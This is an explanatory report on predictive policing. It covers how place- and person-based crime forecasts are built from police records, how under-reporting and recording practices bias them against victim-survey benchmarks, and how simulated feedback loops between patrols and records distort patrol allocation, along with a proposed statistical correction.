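# Accuracy and bias in crime forecasts built on police records, and how to test them before they guide services

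## How crime forecasts are made and what they are used for

Crime forecasting uses past data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Police forces use the estimates to plan patrols, and some cities and charities use them to choose where to spend money on prevention. When police act on the forecasts, the practice is usually called predictive policing. Forecasting is based on the repeated finding by criminologists that crime is concentrated in a small number of places and among a small share of people.

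Most of these models are trained on recorded crime, meaning the incidents entered in police data. This data omits crimes that police did not record, which criminologists call the dark figure of crime. Many disputes about crime forecasts stem from this omission.

Crime forecasts cover either places or people. A place forecast predicts how much crime a small area will have in a given period, such as one city block during one night shift. A person forecast predicts a named individual's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The best-known American example is the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police launched in 2012. The list scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", as shooter or victim, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review of the field by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

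### From a burglary to a ranked list

Suppose that someone breaks into a flat in Los Angeles while the tenant is at work. If she does not call the police, the burglary becomes part of the dark figure, the crime that is missing from police records. If she does, an officer takes a report, picks a crime category and enters the address and a time, which is partly a guess because the flat was empty all day.

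Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how a system that three divisions of the Los Angeles police tried between 2011 and 2013 processed crime reports. Once an hour, software on the police server sent the date, time, type and address of new crimes to outside servers, which converted each address into map coordinates. The map was a grid of squares 150 metres on a side, about the size of a city block, and each crime became a dated event in one square. At four every morning, the program re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of records, scored every square and selected the top twenty. The Foothill division covers 119 square kilometres, or roughly 5,300 squares, so the selected squares made up 0.38% of its area. Commanders printed the map for roll call, and officers spent their free time on shift in the marked squares,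 where they could decide what to do.

Models with more inputs are trained on a table in which each row is one square in one period. The final column holds the target variable, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, here the number of burglaries recorded in the square during that period. The other columns hold what was on file before the period began. In a person forecast, the rows are people. Their records pass through one more filter than records about places, because the burglary enters the table only if the police attach a name to it, either the tenant's as a victim or a suspect's after an arrest.

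A ranked list does not determine the response to it. A council could offer free window locks to tenants in the same twenty squares. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green space.

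The tenant's burglary is a reported incident, one that a victim or witness brings to the police. If she called, it would have entered the data no matter where the patrol cars were that day. A discovered incident is one that officers find themselves, such as drugs found during a stop, so its chance of being recorded depends on where the officers are. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate the two because discovered incidents can create a feedback loop, in which forecasts direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records shape the next forecasts.

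Real data feeds mix reports from victims with incidents reported by officers. The chief executive of PredPol, for years the most widely used forecasting product in the United States, said that it used crime data "as reported to the police by the victims themselves". But experts and police told The Markup for *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the feed also included incidents reported by officers. The company advised clients against forecasting drug offences because officers have so much discretion over them. Four of the 38 agencies in the investigation forecast them anyway.

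### Three families of models

To make the simplest forecast, an analyst ranks areas by the number of crimes recorded there over the past week, month or year and assumes that the ranking will hold. The analyst can also give recent crimes more weight. To pick areas for a well-known foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, researchers added up three years of crime, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 from the latest year to the earliest. A kernel density map replaces each past crime with a small hill centred on its location and adds the hills together, so several burglaries on adjoining streets form one peak even if no single block had more than one. Analysts often compute these maps over a sliding window of several weeks. Both methods are used for hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on small areas with high past crime counts. Both also provide a baseline, the simple method that a more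 elaborate model has to beat.

PredPol's method belongs to the self-exciting point processes, models in which each crime temporarily raises the predicted rate of crime nearby. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. The reasoning behind it is that burglars tend to return: a break-in makes another one close by more likely for a while. In the version that Mohler and colleagues tested, the predicted rate of crime in square n at time t is

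λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier crimes i in that square and tᵢ is the time of each. The term μₙ is the background rate. It does not change over the period of the data, and it is high where the past year brought many crimes, so it stands in for whatever makes a place chronically risky without naming the cause. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades, with an average delay of 1/ω.

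Suppose, for illustration, that the background rate is 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after the break-in at the flat, the predicted rate rises by θω = 0.02, from 0.01 to 0.03 burglaries a day. The increase shrinks to about 0.007 after ten days and 0.001 after a month. Summed over all future days, the increase equals θ, or a fifth of a burglary. As long as θ stays below 1, each chain of triggered crimes dies out.

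Nobody observes which crimes triggered which, so the program has to estimate it. It starts with a guess at the parameters and uses them to compute, for every pair of crimes in a square, the probability that the earlier one triggered the later one. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle.

In practice, the background rate seems to have determined much of the forecast. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of the model's squares reappeared on the next day's list and 62% were still there a month later, whereas only 27% of a human analyst's squares reappeared the next day. The equation also has no term for police activity. If a patrol scares off a burglar, or an officer finds a crime that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the model treats the resulting count like any other. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol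 in effect predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, rather than where crime will happen.

The third family adds features other than past crime. Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, matches crime records with features of the surroundings, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and scores each place by the features it has. It can therefore flag a place where the police have yet to record any crime. Machine-learning methods use far more features and search for the combinations that best predict the target variable. Newton, Hunter and colleagues (2025) planned an analysis of this broad kind for prevention work in Britain, combining police records with road maps, points of interest, green space, the 2021 census and deprivation indices to predict where and when children are most likely to be involved in violence. These models still depend on police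 data. If the target variable is a recorded assault, the model identifies which surroundings go with recorded assaults, so anything that makes assaults less likely to be recorded in some areas will also affect the scores.

### Two meanings of bias

The word "bias" has two meanings in this field, so people often misunderstand each other when they argue about it. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between predicted and true risk, for an area, a group or overall. "Bias" can also mean an unequal burden, where one group gets more patrols, stops or visits than another, whether or not the forecasts are accurate.

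Suppose two neighbourhoods of the same size, North and South, have 100 and 50 burglaries a year, and patrols are assigned in proportion to the forecast. If every victim calls the police, a model trained on the records forecasts 100 and 50, and North gets twice the patrols. North then carries more of the burden of policing, even though the forecast has no statistical bias. If only half of North's victims call, while all of South's still do, the records contain 50 burglaries for each neighbourhood. The model then forecasts 50 for each, and they get equal patrols. Someone who audited only the patrols would find nothing wrong, although the forecast for North is half the true number.

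In 2021 The Markup, working with the news site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million predictions made by PredPol's software. It found that the fewer White residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there. Around one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, the software issued 2,900 predictions in 29 months, against 154 in a mostly White area four miles away. Asked about such disparities, the company replied that its software mirrored reported crime rates. Both statements can be true. The disparity is evidence of an unequal burden, but it does not show on its own whether the forecasts were wrong. The company's reply does not settle that either, because reported crime can differ from the crime that actually occurs.

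In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders described a change to the algorithm that spread predictions more evenly between groups but made them match later crime reports less well. The company did not adopt the change, and its chief executive said it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That may be true, but comparing predictions with later reports cannot establish it if some groups of victims report crimes less often than others, as survey evidence suggests they do.

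### What a wrong score costs

The harm done by a wrong forecast depends on how the forecast is used. If a city gives a mentoring place to a child who does not need it, the city wastes the price of the place and may keep out another child who needs it more. An unneeded police stop harms the person stopped. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that predicting crime where none occurs is "a destructive issue", because bad things can happen wherever police go. The Markup also cites a study in which Black and Latino boys stopped by police later suffered more emotional distress, which in turn led to more delinquent behaviour.

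Let p be the probability that the need is real, G the gain from acting when it is, and C the harm from acting when it is not. Acting does more good than harm on average when pG exceeds (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(G + C). Suppose, using invented figures, that a needed mentoring place does nine units of good and an unneeded one does one unit of harm. Any child with a risk above 10% should then get an offer. If a justified stop does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, the threshold is 50%, so a score of 20% would justify the offer but not the stop. In practice, G is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because it depends on the treatment effect, the change in outcomes that the intervention causes, which a risk forecast does not estimate. For example, a boy at high risk of being shot may gain nothing from a particular mentor.

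Residents are also most at risk from forecasts that are too high when the forecasts are used to assign patrols, but from forecasts that are too low when they are used to allocate help. In the second case, a neighbourhood whose victims seldom call the police loses services it needs.

Some responses to forecasts are hard to classify as either enforcement or support. Focused deterrence programmes identify the people at highest risk of violence, warn them directly and offer them social services. In Chicago, police visited and warned Robert McDaniel, a man with a short criminal record, because an algorithm had flagged him. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office sent deputies on repeated visits, often at night, to residents whom its programme had marked as likely offenders, some of them minors. In 2024 the office settled a civil-rights suit, ended the programme for good and acknowledged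 that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

### Who uses forecasts in 2026

PredPol grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, and became a company in 2012. Customers received maps with boxes 500 feet on a side, computed from the time, place and type of past crimes. In 2020 Los Angeles dropped the product and Santa Cruz, the company's home town, banned predictive policing. The firm renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. In a statement reprinted in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021), it said that "predictive" did not accurately describe the business and that some customers had switched off the predictions and were drawing their own patrol areas. Geolitica ceased operations at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over its customers and engineers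 but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product. The R Street Institute judges that stand-alone forecasting products have largely receded in the United States and that prediction is now part of wider suites of police software. Person-based targeting also continues. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* pages relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

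Britain is building more crime forecasting systems. Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 police forces that have used forecasting or profiling systems, 32 of them for places. Eleven have used tools that assess individuals, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. In August 2025 the UK government's press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced a crime map for England and Wales, due to be fully operational by 2030. The map may combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders, which would make the distinction between place and person forecasts less clear. The project's second phase began in April 2026. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes street-level maps of knife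 crime, theft and other offences, and pilots that use the maps alongside policing and community interventions.

Agencies may therefore use the same map to send an officer to one street and a youth worker to the next, based on scores from a model trained largely on police records. What must they know about the model before they use its scores to allocate resources?

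## What police records leave out, measured against victim surveys and other records

They need to know how much crime is missing from the records that the model learned from, and whether the missing share is the same everywhere. If 40% of crimes reach the police data in every area, the model underestimates crime everywhere but still puts the areas in the right order. If the share differs between areas, a real difference can disappear from the records, as it did between North and South, or the order can even reverse. Suppose East has 80 crimes in a year and West has 100. If half of East's crimes reach the data but only 35% of West's do, the police record 40 crimes in East and 35 in West.

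If police records miss the same share of crime in every area, the gap doesn't change how a forecast ranks those areas for patrol. But a council that uses the forecast to decide how many places a victim-support service needs will plan for only 40 of every 100 victims.

### How surveys estimate unreported crime

Statisticians estimate C from victimisation surveys, in which interviewers visit or phone a random sample of households and ask about crimes during a fixed recent period, whether or not anyone called the police. Statisticians weight each answer by the number of people in the population the respondent represents, then add up the weighted crimes. Interviewers also ask whether the police found out about each crime. The reporting rate is the weighted total of crimes the police knew about divided by the weighted total of all crimes in the survey.

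The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews everyone aged 12 or over in sampled households every six months for three and a half years. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimated that there were 8.2 burglaries per 1,000 households in 2024. Police had heard of 3.4 of these, a reporting rate of about 41%. The table gives the survey's reporting rates for the main offences.

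| Offence (United States) | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

The reporting rates for vehicle theft, burglary and simple assault barely changed between the two years. Those for robbery and rape changed by 20 to 30 percentage points. Both changes are statistically significant by the usual tests, but victims' habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. Few people in any sample have suffered these crimes, and in 2024 the survey's managers also gave half the sample a new questionnaire, which left 109,000 respondents for these figures. About 0.18% of people were robbed that year, so the reporting rate for robbery is based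 on roughly 200 respondents. An analyst who wants to correct a robbery forecast should pool several years of survey data.

In England and Wales, interviewers for the victim survey ask one randomly chosen person aged 16 or over in each selected household about crimes in the previous 12 months. The *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports 31,350 interviews in the year to March 2026. Police learned of only 42% of the crimes in categories comparable with their own data. Reporting rates differ considerably between offences, according to ONS.

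Victim surveys miss some crime too. Neither survey covers homicide, drug possession or crimes against businesses, and both depend on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Their estimates also depend on the questions asked. For 2024, the new American questionnaire produced an estimate of 28.7 violent crimes per 1,000 people, against 23.3 from the old one, according to Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. The new estimate was about 60% higher for rape and sexual assault but almost the same for robbery. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the increase was generally largest for the crimes that victims most often fail to report. The preliminary 2025 figures include no reporting rates, so it is not yet clear how the new questions will change those rates.

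A British comparison casts more doubt on the surveys as a measure of violence. ONS divides the number of crimes police recorded by the number of comparable crimes that survey respondents said the police knew about. The ratio would be 1 if police recorded every report and the survey missed nothing. It was 0.73 in the year to March 2015, which is consistent with police losing reports. By the year to March 2023 it had reached 1.81, and it is now 1.66 overall and 2.62 for violence. Police recording improved over those years, but better recording alone cannot push the ratio above 1. ONS attributes part of the excess to victims outside the survey, such as children under 16 and people outside ordinary households. It attributes another part to the survey itself, because victims of domestic violence often do not disclose it in a face-to-face interview at home and because statisticians cap the repeat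 incidents they count per victim. A survey's reporting rate for assault therefore covers only the assaults that respondents are willing to disclose.

### Where a crime drops out of the data

A crime can drop out of the data, or enter it wrongly, at several points between the event and the forecast. One is the victim's decision whether to call the police. Victims who didn't call told the American interviewers that they feared reprisals, thought the police could not or would not help, or considered the matter private or trivial. In 2024 the police learned of 22% of violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% for those aged 35 to 49. This gap matters most for services. If British teenagers report as seldom as American ones, a model trained on police records to predict where children suffer violence, such as the one Newton and colleagues planned in Britain, may be trained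 on little more than a fifth of the relevant events.

The officer then has to decide whether the report describes a crime. Inspectors in England and Wales measure this step by checking calls and incident logs for crimes that should have been recorded. In 2014 police recorded an estimated 80.5% of the crimes reported to them, with a margin of error of two percentage points either way, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation. The rate was 89% for burglary, 74% for sexual offences and 67% for violence. By 2025 it had risen to 94.8% overall and 93.6% for violence. Combined with the reporting rate of 42%, the overall figure suggests that about 40% of comparable crime now enters the data and that nearly all the rest is never reported to the police.

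Better recording also causes a problem for forecasters. If the public had reported the same number of assaults in 2014 and 2025, police would have recorded 40% more of them in 2025. A model trained on records from both years would treat that increase as a rise in violence.

Police forces also differ in how much reported crime they record. Inspectors estimated in 2024 that Hertfordshire police recorded 75.7% of reported violence, and a year later that Essex, the neighbouring force, recorded 96.2%. At those rates, if both forces received the same number of reports of assault, Essex would record 27% more. The inspectorate has since closed its formal concern about Hertfordshire (Wilsher, 2025, *Hertfordshire Constabulary*), but a model trained on several years of data could still include the old records. A map of all England and Wales, like the one the government is building, has to account for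 such differences at every force boundary.

Next, the officer picks a category. A report of harassment by a neighbour may stay in the incident log as anti-social behaviour, which does not count as a crime. In 2025 inspectors found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the offences in cases of targeted anti-social behaviour, according to The Independent's *Almost 300,000 crimes not recorded by police last year* (2025). Officers can also record a crime as something less serious. The inspector general of the Los Angeles police reported in 2015 that the department had filed more than 25,000 aggravated assaults as minor ones between 2008 and 2014. Correct filing would have raised its count of serious assaults by about 36%. These errors would have seriously affected a model of serious assault, but they would have done little harm to the field trial of the forecasting model in Los Angeles during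 those years, because it targeted burglary and car crime.

Crime totals also depend on counting rules. If an intruder breaks into a flat and assaults the tenant, police in England and Wales normally record one crime, the more serious of the two, while police in Scotland record both. Forces sometimes record too many crimes, and in *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025), the police inspectorate HMICFRS warns that this distorts the data too.

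Mapping software then converts the address to a point on a map, often by estimating its position from the range of house numbers on that stretch of street. In 2001 the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe checked this method against land-parcel maps of Sydney's eastern suburbs, using more than 20,000 addresses. It put between 5% and 7.5% of them in the wrong census area. The share is probably higher for squares 150 metres wide, because more addresses lie close to a boundary. Crimes with no usable address are left out of some products, including the public crime map on the Police.uk website.

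Police records also include incidents that officers discover themselves rather than hear about from a victim or witness. More patrols can raise the count of these incidents while crime stays the same or falls. In the Philadelphia foot patrol experiment of 2009, Ratcliffe and colleagues sent officers on foot to randomly chosen violent hot spots for about 12 weeks. Violent crime there fell by 23% relative to the comparison areas, while the number of drug incidents that police detected in the patrolled areas rose by 15%. Crime in the patrolled areas would therefore have appeared to fall in a model trained on violence and to rise in one trained on drug incidents.

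Forecasts about individuals also need a named suspect, and police often never identify one. In the year to March 2025, police in England and Wales closed 42.1% of victim-based offences and 70.8% of thefts without identifying a suspect, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. A list of known thieves therefore covers only the people behind a minority of recorded thefts, and most thefts are not in police records.

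### Differences between neighbourhoods and groups

The accuracy of a ranking depends on how a varies from one area to the next. This variation is nearly impossible to measure directly at the scale on which police use forecasts. The survey in England and Wales aims for at least 585 interviews in each police force area, which can contain thousands of neighbourhoods and city blocks. Most blocks have no respondents in a given year.

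Criminologists estimate how much crime goes unknown to the police in small areas by combining survey answers with census data about each place, a method called small-area estimation. David Buil-Gil, Juanjo Medina and Natalie Shlomo applied it to England and Wales in *Measuring the dark figure of crime in geographic areas* (2021). Among towns and cities, they found that the share of crime unknown to the police was higher in small deprived cities and in wealthy municipalities. Among neighbourhoods, it was higher in suburban areas with little housing and many residents who had no qualifications, were immigrants or belonged to non-Asian minorities. The share therefore varies from place to place, but it does not simply rise or fall with wealth. When a neighbourhood has few or no survey respondents, its estimate mostly reflects what similar places are like, so it would not reveal a street where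 residents have fallen out with the local police for reasons particular to that street.

Police counts for small areas would be unreliable even if all victims were equally likely to report. Suppose that victims report 42% of crimes, each deciding independently. In a district with 1,000 crimes, the police will hear of about 420, and that number will typically vary by 16, or 4%. In a block with ten crimes, they will hear of about four, typically varying by 1.6, or 37%. One block could easily have three recorded crimes and another six, even though ten took place in each. In 2021 Buil-Gil, Angelo Moretti and Samuel Langton simulated the population of Manchester and its crimes, using survey data to determine which crimes reached the police. Maps of the recorded crimes were less accurate for very small areas than for larger ones. Criminologists have been moving towards ever smaller units because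 crime is so concentrated, and forecasting software has done the same, which makes locations more precise but counts less reliable.

Some analyses tolerate these errors better than others. *The impact of measurement error in regression models using police recorded crime rates* (2022), by Jose Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil, Ian Brunton-Smith and Alexandru Cernat, models the recorded crime rate R as the true rate C multiplied by a factor a, which represents under-recording. Taking logarithms gives log R = log C + log a. If a is the same everywhere, log a drops out of any comparison between areas. If a varies at random, it adds noise. If a varies with something in the model, such as deprivation, differences in reporting appear in the results as differences in crime, and no transformation removes the error. A simulation for Bogotá has examined how this affects the choice of hot spots.

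Critics of predictive policing raise differences by race most often. In the national survey, the police learned of at least as large a share of violent crimes against Black victims as against White victims. Tapp and Coen report that the shares were 56% for Black victims and 42% for White victims in 2023. In 2024 they were 51% and 48%, a difference small enough to be noise given the halved sample. For violence, these results do not support the common claim that Black Americans report less crime because they trust the police less, and that police data therefore understate crime against them.

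The mix of crimes explains very little of the 14-point gap in reporting rates that the survey found between Black and White victims in 2023. Serious crimes made up a larger share of the violence against Black victims, and victims report serious violence more often. But if both groups had reported serious and simple assaults at the same national rates, this difference would have produced a gap of less than one percentage point. Taken at face value, the 2023 rates mean that equal numbers of violent crimes against the two groups would lead to a third more reported incidents with Black victims. A forecast built on those reports would be too high for Black neighbourhoods relative to White ones, the reverse of what the trust argument predicts.

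Trust in the police can break down locally without showing in national averages. Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk (2016) studied emergency calls in Milwaukee after a newspaper revealed that police officers had beaten a Black man, Frank Jude. They estimated that residents made about 22,000 fewer calls over the following year and that more than half of the missing calls would have come from Black neighbourhoods. In 2020 Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data and disputed that any such drop had occurred. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk defended their result. A force needs to examine its own call records and survey its own residents to find out whether local people have become less willing to call.

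### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Many forecasts about individuals predict arrest because offending itself is not recorded. Courts in the United States use similar scores to decide on bail, sentencing and parole. Developers often defend forecasts of arrest for violent crime by saying that police have less discretion over violence than over drugs, so arrests for violence should match offending more closely.

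Riccardo Fogliato, Alice Xiang and colleagues examined that defence in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They used the FBI's incident-based data, in which police record the details of each crime they know about, including a description of the offender and whether anyone was arrested. For violent crimes in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, they compared how likely police were to arrest offenders described as Black and offenders described as White. The size of the racial difference, and even its direction, depended on the type and circumstances of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence.

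Arrest for violence is not a neutral measure of offending, because the chance of arrest depends on where and how someone offends. But the data do not show that police are consistently more likely to arrest Black violent offenders, so a fixed correction to Black people's scores would be wrong for many offences and places.

Much remains open, partly because the data include only crimes that the police knew about. In 2024, the police never learned of more than half of the violent crimes in the victim survey. If victims report offenders of one race more readily, that skews the data before the police record anything. The offender's race comes from a victim or witness, who may be mistaken or not know. In the victim survey, the offender's race was unknown in 19% of violent incidents. The agencies that supplied such detailed data in those years were also not a random sample of the country's police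 agencies.

Risk scores usually predict whether someone will be arrested at least once within a year or two, which differs from the chance of arrest for a single crime. If the chance of arrest per crime is p and someone commits n crimes, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the arrests are independent. With p at 20%, someone who offends once has a 20% chance of arrest and someone who offends five times has a 67% chance. If p is 30% for another group, the figures are 30% and 83%. The bias in the target variable is largest, in proportion, for people who offend rarely, and an unjustified place on a police list is also hardest to defend for them.

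### Records from departments under investigation

The errors described so far could occur in a police force that follows the law. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford studied forces that had broken it. They use "dirty data" to mean records shaped by unlawful or biased practices, including planted evidence, false reports and manipulated crime figures. They identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting systems while under government investigation or court-supervised reform for such practices. They then used court files, investigators' reports and public documents to check whether records from that period could have reached the forecasting system.

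The evidence varies in strength across their three main cases. For Chicago, they conclude that such records went directly into the city's system. For New Orleans, they infer an extremely high risk from the documented misconduct and litigation. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the misconduct was well documented, but too little about the forecasting systems was public for them to judge.

Richardson and colleagues established that police departments ran forecasting systems without keeping discredited records out of them, but did not measure how those records changed the forecasts. That would require training the same model with and without the suspect records and comparing the two forecasts, and they had no access to the models. The effect would depend on what the model predicts. False drug arrests would change a list based on arrest histories, but they would hardly affect a forecast of burglaries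 that victims report. Pressure on officers to make crime figures look good affects victims' reports as well, so it could distort both kinds of forecast.

### Ranking offences by completeness

The table uses these differences to rank offences roughly by how completely they enter police data. Its reporting percentages are American, for 2024, and its recording percentages are from England and Wales. Ranking burglary above assault is a judgement. American victims report assault slightly more often than burglary. With the 2014 recording rates for England and Wales, about 36% of burglaries and 32% of assaults would have reached the data, but with the 2025 rate for violence, the figure for assault would be higher than that for burglary. The table still places assault lower because surveys miss much domestic violence and because officers can downgrade an assault more easily than a burglary. Gunshot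 injury's place at the top of the ranking partly explains its appeal as a target variable for forecasts about people.

| Offence, most complete first | Evidence | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot injury | Police learned of 75% of all gun crimes, a figure that includes threats; the rate for injuries alone should be higher | Most wounds need hospital treatment, and most US states require medical staff to notify the police |
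| Vehicle theft | 75% reported, counting attempts | Owners need a police report for an insurance claim and want the vehicle back |
| Burglary | 41% reported; police recorded 89% of reports in 2014 | Insurance encourages reporting, but many victims see no point when the loss is small or the burglar failed to get in |
| Assault | 69% of aggravated and 40% of simple assaults reported; police recorded 67% of reported violence in 2014 and 94% in 2025 | Victims may fear the attacker or consider the matter private, and officers have to judge how serious it was |
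| Drug possession | No rate available from victim surveys | Nobody involved has a reason to call the police, so most records depend on where officers search |

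## Mathematical models and simulations of patrols feeding their own data

If police use a forecast to choose where to search for drugs, an area could stay at the top of the list mainly because officers keep going there. Researchers can't easily observe this feedback loop in a real city because they would need to know how much crime each area really has. Instead, they have built simulated cities, in which they set the true amount of crime and check whether the forecasts match it.

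### Two neighbourhoods and one officer

The simplest of these cities has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. Ensign and colleagues represent its police records as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each ball stands for one recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and spends the day in the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The officer is therefore more likely to visit the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, and only the neighbourhood the officer visits can gain a record.

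The model favours the police in one respect by assuming that the chance of finding a crime on a visit equals the neighbourhood's true crime rate, so the officer is equally observant in both places. Ensign and colleagues count the outcome as correct if each neighbourhood's share of patrols matches its share of crime.

Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. As records accumulate, A's share of the balls settles at a value drawn at random from the beta distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share averages 60% and typically falls within about five percentage points of that. So if the police used to patrol one of two identical neighbourhoods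 more heavily, they would keep roughly the old division indefinitely. More data does not correct the error, because the old records determine where the officer collects the new ones.

Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B has 11/21 of the crime, so its fair share of patrols is about 52.4%. If the urn starts evenly split, B receives that share of the new balls. But once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, the officer visits B more often and is also more likely to find crime on each visit, so B's share of new balls rises to 54.8%. When B's share of the urn reaches 54.8%, B receives 57.1% of new balls. B's share keeps rising in this way, and in the long run B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, however small the difference in crime rates.

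The proof does not establish the speed of the process, which is extremely slow when the rates are this close. If the urn grows smoothly, A's records increase as the 10/11 power of B's. Starting from 100 records each, B would need more than three centuries of daily patrols to reach even a 60% share. Real forecasting systems can drift faster because they use only recent records (365 days' worth in the Los Angeles trial), so each new record changes the mix more.

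Ensign and colleagues modeled this limited memory by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They then ran the model with drug crime figures for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. These areas started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. In proportion to these rates, the area with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

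### When residents also report crime

Ensign and colleagues then add reported incidents to the urn, which so far contains only discovered ones. Each day, residents of both neighbourhoods report incidents at a rate that matches the true crime rate, and the officer still adds incidents discovered in the neighbourhood visited. Two weights that sum to 1 set how much each source counts.

Let x be the busiest Oakland area's share of patrols, and give both sources a weight of one half. On an average day the busiest area gains ½ × 3.69 × x balls from the officer and ½ × 3.69 from residents, or 1.845(1 + x) in total. The other area gains 1.41(2 − x). The split stops moving when the busiest area's share of the new balls equals its share x of the urn. Rearranging that condition gives the quadratic equation

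f(x) = −0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0.

When f(x) is positive the share is rising, and when it is negative the share is falling. The equation has two solutions, 0.599 and −7.08. The urn settles only at a solution where the slope f′(x) is negative, because a share that drifts slightly too high then comes back down. Here f′(x) = −0.87x − 2.82, which is −3.34 at the first solution and +3.34 at the second. The long-run share is therefore 59.9%, against a correct figure of 56.7%. (Readers who repeat the calculation should apply the slope condition themselves. The general formula printed in the paper gives the wrong solution if A is the busier area.)

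Repeating the calculation with other weights shows how much the result depends on the source of the records. The middle column gives the share of records that officers discovered at each weight. That share is lower than the weight because residents report from both areas every day, while the officer visits only one.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Share of records discovered by officers | Long-run share of patrols for the busiest area (correct share: 56.7%) |
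|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 34% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 83% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reports from residents reduce the error without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, and the remaining error is smaller when officers discover fewer of the records themselves. When officers discover a third of all records, the busiest area's share of patrols is about three percentage points too high. When they discover a twentieth, it is less than half a point too high. The error is somewhat larger when the areas differ more. If the second area is chosen at random and has a rate of 2.36, the busiest area should get 61% of patrols but gets 66% at equal weights.

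Burglary and vehicle theft presumably belong near the top of the table and drug possession near the bottom. So for crimes that victims usually report, patrols that feed their own data should distort a forecast only slightly, provided that victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police. If reporting rates differ between areas, the forecast will be wrong even without feedback.

### Discarding records where patrols are frequent

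Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the records before they reach the forecasting software. In the urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the second ball will have A's colour 90% of the time, so officers discard the records of 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B.

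Suppose that the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and that the officer finds a crime on half of all visits. Over 1,000 days, 900 visits to A produce 450 crime records and 100 visits to B produce 50. After the discards, 45 records remain for each. In general, if x is the chance that the officer visits A on a given day, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chance that the day adds a record for A is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance for B is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the records accumulate in the ratio of the true crime rates however the visits are divided.

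An analyst can make the same correction without discarding data by dividing each neighbourhood's discovered incidents by its share of patrols. In the example, this gives 450/0.9 and 50/0.1, or 500 for each. Reported incidents don't need the correction. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others.

Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol's algorithm over 300 simulated years, training the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the repair, the split of patrols between the two busiest areas varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct figure, even when the data included many reported incidents. With the repair, the split was still noisy but fluctuated around the correct figure.

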